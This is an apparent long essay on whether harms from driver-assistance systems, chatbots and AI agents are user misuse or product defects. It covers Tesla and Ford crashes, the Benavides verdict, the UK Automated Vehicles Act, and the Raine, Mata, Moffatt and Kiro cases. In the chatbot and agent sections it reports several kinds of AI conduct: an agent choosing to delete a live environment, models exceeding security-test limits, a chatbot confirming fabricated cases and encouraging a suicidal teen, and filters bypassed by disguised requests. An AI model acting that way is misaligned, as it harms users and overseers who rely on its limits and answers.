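Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes a free software update, sent to the cars, that added controls and alerts. According to Teslarati, the update added checks when drivers engaged the automatic steering and when they used it away from highways, and it could eventually suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla kept all of the automation and tried to make drivers supervise it better.

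Within five months of the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that had received the update and early results from the agency's own tests. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it. This is a serious weakness, because the drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the ones most likely to turn it off.

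The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because some of the more than 2 million cars would crash even with an excellent remedy. To judge the remedy by crashes, NHTSA would have to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 98.8 percent of the cars had received the remedy by January 2026. That rate is unusually high for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers now watch the road.

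### Full Self-Driving when the cameras cannot see

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also handles city streets and turns, but the driver must still supervise it. NHTSA's most advanced inquiry into it concerns how it performs in glare, fog or dust. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021, and the system now relies entirely on cameras. Its software is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

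In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an improvement in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks limits in Tesla's data may have led to an undercount of such crashes.

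A driver looking at fog can't tell that the car has lost track of the vehicle ahead, which happened in some of these crashes. Norman described the same problem with silent autopilots. Tesla could argue that an attentive driver can see fog as well as any camera and should slow down, but a driver who has watched the car brake correctly for months has good reason to expect it to brake again.

NHTSA has several other inquiries into Tesla's systems. In October 2025 it began to investigate 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights. The news agency Xinhua reported that these included 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In June 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies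 he was using an automated driving system. His claim needs to be checked against the car's data, since he has an obvious reason to blame the car.

NHTSA closed two inquiries in 2026 without a recall. The first, closed in April, was into a Tesla feature that moves the car remotely at low speed. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the incidents were rare and minor, and Tesla had updated the software. The second, closed in July, was a four-year inquiry into cars that braked for no apparent reason.

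### Ford BlueCruise and the limits of watching the driver

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and uses a camera to check that they are looking at the road, which should work better than a sensor in the wheel. But in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise drove into stationary vehicles at highway speed and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, according to Collision Repair Mag.

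Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the driver in San Antonio, Texas, was looking at the car's central display just before hitting a stopped Honda at 74 mph. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk, probably using a phone, and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, the latter from overreliance on BlueCruise and its misuse. It also found that Ford contributed by letting the system run at excessive speed.

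The Philadelphia driver is about as blameworthy as a driver can be, and a carmaker can't stop people from drinking before they drive. But the car measured its own speed, and its driver assistance could have been designed not to operate at 27 mph over the limit. Ford has said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention. That fairly describes what the driver agreed to, but it doesn't explain why the system should help someone speed through a work zone.

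The NTSB asked Ford to reduce speeding while BlueCruise is in use and to improve drivers' attention. It also asked for federal performance standards for partial automation, better driver monitoring, and requirements for crash data recording. In the United States, companies have mostly decided for themselves how strictly to monitor drivers. In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems and found 11 poor, including those of Ford and Tesla, and none good.

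Stricter monitoring also has limits. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond quickly to the attention reminders, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also did more things other than driving between reminders. Reminders can therefore teach drivers to respond to them without keeping their attention on driving. Looking away is harder when a camera monitors the driver's eyes, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

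### The Benavides verdict

Unlike regulators, who decide whether to change a product, a jury in a damages case has to divide responsibility for one crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

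McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that no car could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it on roads like this one, and had led people to trust it too much. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault between them:

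| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| McGee's share, at 67 percent of the fault | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share, at 33 percent | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.6 million |

This is comparative fault, in which each party is responsible for its share of the harm. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial. If the jury had awarded only compensation, Tesla would have owed a third of the total. The punitive damages, meant to punish the company and deter others, made the amount it owed almost six times as large.

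The Benavides verdict was the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB. California juries had found for Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial.

The jury's split is reasonable if both the driver and the design contributed, but nobody can derive 33 percent from the evidence. The right split depends partly on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. He might have reached for the phone anyway, as drivers did before cars could steer themselves. Or he might have waited, or looked down for one second instead of several, knowing that nothing else was steering. The crash data record only what he did with Autopilot, so they can't show which of these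 would have happened.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and business groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not convincing by itself, because punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, and a company could behave very badly and still cause only a third of the harm. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant, and it depends on what Tesla knew and how it described Autopilot.

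The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features not standard in the industry. A carmaker can't know in advance what the law requires if it must add every safeguard a jury can imagine. But if the industry standard defined a safe design, carmakers could all avoid liability by adopting the same weak driver monitoring. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

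Some Florida politicians have tried to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems by statute. Their bill, which would also have allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, died in committee in March 2026. Electrek notes that the bill's arguments overlap with those the state attorney general's office later made to the appeals court. How such rules would change the behavior of makers and drivers is a separate question from who was at fault in Key Largo.

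### A British rule that moves the blame in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead assigns responsibility in advance of any crash. The government can authorize a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The safety principles used to assess this must aim for authorized cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While an authorized system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offense if, for example, the car speeds or runs a red light. The company behind the system must answer to the regulator instead.

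The user-in-charge still has duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. The car can also signal the person to take over, but it must allow enough time, after which the person becomes responsible for the driving. Bainbridge's worry about sudden takeovers applies here too, but the Act partly addresses it by also requiring that an authorized car be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond.

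A 2018 law already requires the insurer to compensate the victims of a crash that an automated car causes while driving itself, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove a flaw in the software first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Act would not have helped Vasquez, McGee or the BlueCruise drivers, because they all had a duty to watch the road. Britain has allowed BlueCruise on its motorways since 2023, but only as driver assistance, so the driver is still responsible. If an authorized car and a car with driver assistance both run a red light while the people in them read email, only the person in the second car has committed an offense. This rule is clear, and it is defensible if the authorized car really is safe without supervision, but it does not settle the dispute about inattentive supervisors.

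The Act addresses the names by allowing the government to reserve certain terms for authorized cars. It also makes it an offense to market other cars in a way likely to confuse people about whether they need to watch the road. The government has said it aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how it works in practice.

### Whether supervised systems reduce crashes

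The makers' strongest argument is that these systems save more people than they harm. If a driver looks down for three seconds, a car that stays in its lane and brakes for traffic is safer than one that doesn't. A few terrible crashes would then be a poor reason to restrict the systems, just as a few deaths from airbags are a poor reason to remove them.

Tesla's published figures appear to support this. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology in use, and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles, which suggests that Autopilot makes driving about nine times as safe.

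NHTSA pointed out a problem with such comparisons when it closed its Autopilot investigation. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and its published rates usually count only these. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no phone signal or the impact damages its antenna. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's data link had not reported.

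An invented example shows how much the definition of a crash matters. Suppose that ordinary drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and that a carmaker reports one airbag crash every 5 million miles. Its cars look ten times as safe. But if only 18 percent of the ordinary crashes set off an airbag, ordinary drivers have one airbag crash about every 2.8 million miles, and the carmaker's cars look less than twice as safe.

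Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with other Teslas avoids most of this problem, because Tesla counts crashes the same way for both. It also counts a crash against Autopilot if the system switched off within five seconds of the impact, so crashes in which the driver takes over at the last moment are still included. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets with or without Autopilot. They may also switch it off in heavy rain or at complicated junctions, and crashes there then count as manual driving. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for the type of road and the age of the drivers, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

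Insurance data are less open to this objection, because insurers receive claims whether or not an airbag deployed. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister institute studied partly automated BMWs and Nissans and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. Nissans with the system crashed less often, but that was also true on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. By contrast, the IIHS had earlier found that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half.

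That difference fits the earlier evidence on fighter jets and trains, because emergency braking also leaves the driver in charge until a crash is close. A system that steers for an hour can prevent the same crashes but may also cause some by letting the driver's attention drift. Carmakers can therefore truthfully say that their safety technology prevents crashes even if they haven't shown that hands-free steering does.

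The driverless-taxi data don't settle this either, since those cars have no driver whose attention could lapse. A fair test of driver assistance would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, with and without the system in use, and would count every crash above a fixed severity. NHTSA requires companies to report many crashes that involve these systems, but not how many miles drivers cover with the systems on, so outsiders can't calculate the crash rate.

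## Chatbots and AI agents: misuse by the user or a defect in the product

Carmakers can argue that a driver who crashes on Autopilot had agreed to supervise the system, had passed a driving test and knew what the job was. That argument is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it isn't clear what the user is supposed to supervise, or how. Chatbot users have usually had no training, and they may want help with algebra, a lease or a panic attack.

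### An operator with no training and no set task

Most chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important answers. This is the nearest equivalent to a driver's duty to watch the road. Users can easily check the spelling of a word, but someone who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday often lacks the knowledge to judge the answer, which is why they asked.

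Chatbot users nearly always pass two parts of the test of control used for moral crumple zones. They have time to act, since a conversation rarely requires a response within seconds, and they have the authority to end it. The remaining question is whether they had a fair chance to notice that something was wrong.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it. If he is right, his illness had impaired the judgment he needed to notice the problem. Chatbot users don't have to pass regular medical examinations as airline pilots do, so a company with hundreds of millions of users has to assume that some are seriously ill.

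The three senses of misuse also lead to different conclusions here. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. By his account, he relied on the chatbot too much, which is misuse in the human factors sense. His health question is much harder to call misuse in the product law sense, because a company that offers a tool for almost any question can hardly say that this one fell outside its purpose. Whether he broke the contract depends only on the wording of the terms.

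### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) that their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts within a few months, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. They also allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and gave him information and encouragement that contributed to his death. No court has yet tested these allegations.

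Adam used a version of ChatGPT that ran on the model GPT-4o. His parents claim that its design had three defects:

- **Conflicting instructions.** OpenAI's rules for the model told it to refuse requests about self-harm and point users to help. The rules also told it to "assume best intentions" and, according to the parents, not to ask users what they meant.
- **No automatic stop.** OpenAI's software could end or block a conversation, and it refused requests for copyrighted text, but it never ended one of Adam's conversations about suicide.
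- **Features that encouraged dependence.** ChatGPT stored personal details by default, expressed empathy as a person would, and tended to agree with whatever the user said.

California law has two tests for a design defect, and the parents argue that GPT-4o fails both. Under one, a product is defective if its intended or reasonably foreseeable use is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Under this second test, the parties usually argue about whether the maker could have chosen a safer design.

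The parents' best evidence for a safer design comes from OpenAI's own monitoring. They allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But the software gave a risk score of zero to the last image he uploaded, which his parents regard as plain evidence of danger. A safeguard that assessed the whole history, instead of each message separately, might have caught it.

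They make a similar point about OpenAI's testing. In tests with a single prompt, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time. When OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations, the rate fell to 73.5 percent. The drop suggests that the single-prompt tests missed the conditions in which Adam used ChatGPT. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed a quarter of the people who raised the subject, because test conversations may be harder than typical ones.

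The comparison with copyright is weaker because a user who can't get the text of a novel has lost very little, but a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may be worse off if the conversation ends. False alarms also matter. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone in immediate danger, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but also flags 0.2 percent of all other messages. In 10 million messages, it will flag 990 from people in danger and about 20,000 from people who are not, such as students writing about *Hamlet*, so ending every flagged conversation would be a poor design.

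That is a good reason not to end a conversation over a single flag, but a much weaker reason to do nothing after 377 flags on one account. It doesn't justify providing dangerous information, because a chatbot can refuse to provide it and still continue the conversation.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered in a court filing in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but arguing that a full reading of the chats showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he used it.

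OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers said that he had broken the terms of use, deliberately worked around the safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using the chatbot the way the company had designed it to work.

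The family's argument has four premises:

1. ChatGPT is a product, so product liability law applies to it.
2. Its design was less safe than consumers would expect, or OpenAI could have made it safer at a reasonable cost.
3. Adam used it in a way that OpenAI could reasonably foresee.
4. The design was a substantial factor in his death.

OpenAI's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adam broke rules that he had accepted and got around safeguards meant to protect him.
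2. ChatGPT repeatedly told him where to get help.
3. He was at serious risk before he ever used ChatGPT.
4. His death therefore resulted from his illness and his misuse, and the design did not cause it.

Both sides accept that Adam was vulnerable and that ChatGPT gave him referrals, but they disagree about what follows from these facts.

The referrals can support either side. Adam received more than 100, which is evidence that he knew help existed and matters for any claim about failure to warn. But they also mean that the system detected a danger more than 100 times and then continued the conversation. Tesla drivers in an IIHS study learned to satisfy attention reminders without paying more attention, and a user who has seen the same hotline message dozens of times may similarly scroll past it. The number of referrals should also be compared with the total number of messages, which, according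 to Adam's parents, peaked at more than 650 a day between him and ChatGPT.

Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death. If he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, then it did not make the difference, and a jury would have to judge how likely that was. But a death can have several causes, and someone who makes an ill person worse is not excused because the person was already ill.

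OpenAI's weakest answer to a claim about the chatbot's design is that the user broke the terms of use. Breaking the terms is misuse in the contract sense, and it may affect what the user can recover under the contract. But the people who break a ban on using a chatbot for self-harm are largely the people the ban is supposed to protect, so the ban does not make the chatbot safe for them.

The claim that Adam disguised his intentions is much stronger. A chatbot can't verify that a question is for a short story, and refusing every such question would turn away many people who are writing fiction. How far this helps OpenAI depends on what else was in the chats. Adam had confided in the chatbot for months, and GPT-4o's memory feature stored details from earlier conversations, which may have made a cover story less believable. OpenAI says the parents quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court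 the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how convincing the disguise was or how the referrals fit into the conversations.

### Whether OpenAI could foresee the use

American courts have long treated some misuse as the maker's responsibility if the maker could foresee it, as in the dispute over overloaded General Motors pickups. For a chatbot, whether OpenAI could foresee the misuse involves several questions with different answers.

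| What OpenAI would have had to foresee | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Teenagers would use ChatGPT | Very strong. Students were among its best-known users. |
| Some would treat it as a confidant | Strong. The parents quote Altman saying that young people use it "as a therapist, a life coach". |
| Some users would be suicidal | Strong. OpenAI wrote rules and tests for this. |
| Some would hide their purpose to get around the filters | Strong. AI companies routinely test for such attempts. |
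| This particular user was in danger | Disputed. Software flagged his messages, but it isn't clear that any employee saw the flags. |

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam's death, so it does not show what the company knew in April. But nothing suggests that such conversations were new, and it would be very hard to argue now that they are unforeseeable.

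Foreseeing a use is not enough to make a company responsible for it. A knife maker can foresee that some customers will hurt themselves, but nobody thinks kitchen knives are defective for that reason, because a knife that can't cut is useless. The dispute therefore depends on whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer without making it much less useful to everyone else. The family has a reasonable case that it could, since refusing to discuss suicide methods with a teenager who has said he is suicidal would take away very little that other users value.

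Foreseeability is more doubtful when the victim is a stranger. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing his plans and no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company with a very large number of users can foresee that one of them will be violent without being able to tell which one. Foreseeability may again depend on what the gunman wrote and how plainly he wrote it.

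### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now one of many similar lawsuits. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve of them into a single proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), seven other sets of plaintiffs had asked for this, and OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, who had sued first, opposed it. The order paused every case until a judge took charge of the group.

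The group had about two dozen suits in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1 it had 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

One of the newer cases in which OpenAI's argument about earlier illness could be tested is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he was healthy and had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. If a court accepts that account, OpenAI will find it harder to attribute his death to something that predated his use of ChatGPT. But the account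 comes from his family's lawyers, and he may have had an illness that nobody noticed.

The main legal dispute so far is over the family's first premise, that ChatGPT is a product rather than a service. Under strict product liability, the plaintiffs must prove a defect but not that the company was careless, and this rule generally does not apply to services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

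Courts have disagreed about whether online platforms and chatbots are products. In 2023 a California court dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook because it found Facebook more like a service. A federal judge in the same state considered whether each disputed feature of social media platforms was a product, rather than classifying the platforms as a whole. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, and treated its chatbot as a product because her claims concerned specific design features. The defendants settled that case before a jury heard it.

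Asking about each feature separately makes sense for ChatGPT too. Whether to store personal details by default or ask a user's age is an ordinary design decision. A particular sentence in a chatbot's answer is less obviously the result of one. National Law Review points out that nobody programs a language model's individual answers, which makes it harder to say what the "safer alternative design" would have been. But the plaintiffs don't need to identify the line of code behind a sentence if they can show that a filter would have stopped it. Even if OpenAI wins this argument altogether, the families could still claim negligence.

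Two other defenses may matter later. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech, but the Florida court was not prepared to accept this argument at such an early stage. Companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from claims over content other people post, but it is doubtful that text generated by a company's own model counts as other people's content.

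The rulings to date have been procedural. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to halt a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The state case focuses on the mother's death and the federal case on her son's, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, and he did not rule on who was at fault.

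No court has yet decided whether GPT-4o was defective, whether Adam Raine's breach of the terms counts against his family, or whether ChatGPT caused his death. Judge Schulman's court has not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble claims that Meta had recently settled. A state can challenge a company's general practices, so these cases may depend less on what one user did.

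### Lawyers who file invented cases

People are much more willing to blame the user when a lawyer files a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot made up. The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research. The results included six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and its reply was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases.

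In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He was harsher about Schwartz and LoDuca continuing to defend the cases after Avianca's lawyers had reported that they couldn't find them and the court had ordered copies.

Courts have good reasons for putting the duty to check citations on the lawyer. Federal rules treat a lawyer's signature as a promise that he or she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The judge and the other side rely on that promise, and the client usually can't check it. Checking is also quick. If it takes three minutes to look up a case in a legal database, a lawyer can check a brief with 20 citations in an hour.

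The test of control counts against the lawyer. The tool's tendency to invent cases has been widely known since 2023, there is usually plenty of time to check the citations before a deadline, and only the lawyer decides what goes into the brief. Schwartz had a partial excuse because he was among the first. He testified that he had not realized ChatGPT could make up cases, which hardly any lawyer could say now.

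Penalties have become heavier. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and wrote that fines and embarrassment were not deterring others. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were false.

The problem has kept growing. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 700 decisions involving AI-invented material, and he was adding several a day. Lawyers' use of AI also grew enormously over those years, so the share of briefs with invented cases may have fallen. But more than two years of sanctions and ridicule did not stop the problem, which suggests that blaming the user, though fair here, is not a sufficient remedy.

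The tools also matter. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested AI research products from the two largest legal publishers. The products gave false or misleading answers to 17 to 33 percent of the questions, although the publishers had advertised them as avoiding the problem. Newer tools are probably better. A program that looked up every citation and marked the ones it couldn't find would catch most invented cases before anyone signed the filing, but the lawyer would still have to read the rest.

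People who represent themselves are a harder case, and they account for a large share of Charlotin's list. They make the same promise when they sign, but they may not have access to a legal database or know that they need one. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI instead of relying only on its remedies against such a user. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, Nippon Life alleges that one person's unsupervised use of ChatGPT in litigation led the chatbot to abuse the legal process and practice law without a license. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI should meet professional standards because ChatGPT is a service, the label OpenAI prefers in California.

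### An airline that disowned its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer had no duty to check the chatbot's answer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and the chatbot's answer included a link to the page containing that policy.

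When Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline pointed out that the correct policy was on its website. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

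Air Canada's two arguments resemble the two explanations. Its argument that the chatbot linked to the correct page implies that the operator, here the customer, should have checked. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why a customer should have to double-check one part of its website against another. The other argument blames the automation to clear the company that chose to use it. Safety engineers who blame automation also examine the decisions of the people who deployed it, which Air Canada's argument leaves out. California's AB 316 now bars a similar defense for companies whose AI causes harm.

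Moffatt and Schwartz both believed a chatbot's false answer, and both could have found the truth in a few minutes. Their cases came out differently because Schwartz was a lawyer with a professional duty to check what he submitted to a court, while Moffatt was a customer asking a company's own chatbot about its policy. The Moffatt decision concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies to any business that lets a chatbot answer questions on its behalf.

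### When the system acts by itself

A chatbot's mistake does harm only when somebody believes it, but an AI agent can do harm directly because it can run programs and change files. The agent's operator may be a trained engineer whose only mistake was choosing the wrong setting days earlier.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to unnamed employees, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied publicly the same day, attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the interruption had affected one service, which customers use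 to track their costs, in one region.

Amazon could blame the user without denying that Kiro carried out the deletion. It said that Kiro normally asks for permission before acting and that the engineer had wider access than expected. Blaming the user is compatible with blaming the product, because the engineer's permissions and Kiro's choice of repair both pass the usual test for a cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the permissions would not have mattered if it had chosen a smaller repair.

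An agent can choose to delete an environment, whereas an ordinary script does so only if somebody has written that instruction. The claim that any tool could have done this is true of the permissions but overlooks that difference. An engineer with the same access could also delete the environment, but most would hesitate to remove a live system to fix it. How often an agent makes that choice is a property of the agent, and Amazon's statement gave no information about it. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the operator explanation. The Financial Times's account relied on unnamed sources.

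Companies sometimes accept both explanations. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models had gone beyond the limits of security tests, and found both that people had misconfigured the tests and that the models' behavior was misaligned.

### Age checks, limits on use and human sign-off

The remedies in these cases depend on who could realistically prevent the next failure.

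| Problem | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to young or ill chatbot users | Age checks, parental controls, automatic safeguards | The company |
| A user who threatens somebody | Blocking the account | The company, or a court |
| Invented citations | Reading every case before signing | The lawyer |
| Agents that damage live systems | A second person's approval | The employer |

The Raines asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, add warnings and parental controls, and automatically end conversations about self-harm. They also want it to delete models built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post saying it hoped to improve safeguards, including content blocking and access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It introduced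 parental controls that September and began estimating users' ages in January 2026, both without a court order. OpenAI's lawyers blamed misuse, but the company still changed the product, much as Tesla did after its dispute with NHTSA.

Age checks misclassify both minors and adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90 percent of them but also mistakes 5 percent of adults for minors. It will restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors. The adults can prove their age by giving up some privacy, so the 10 missed minors are the bigger problem. Identifying a minor also helps only if the software then treats that user differently. An age check would have added little in Adam's case if, as his parents allege, ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that he was 16.

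Mathias Habib died after OpenAI had introduced both measures. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. One case can't show how often the safeguards work. OpenAI could help answer that question by publishing how many such conversations the safeguards interrupt and how many they miss.

Limits on use are blunter. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters, which removes both the risk and any benefit for the users it identifies as minors. Limits can also apply to one person. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge ordered it to stay blocked (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge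 Says*). Blocking one account does not affect other users, but it works only after someone has identified the danger, and a determined person may open another account.

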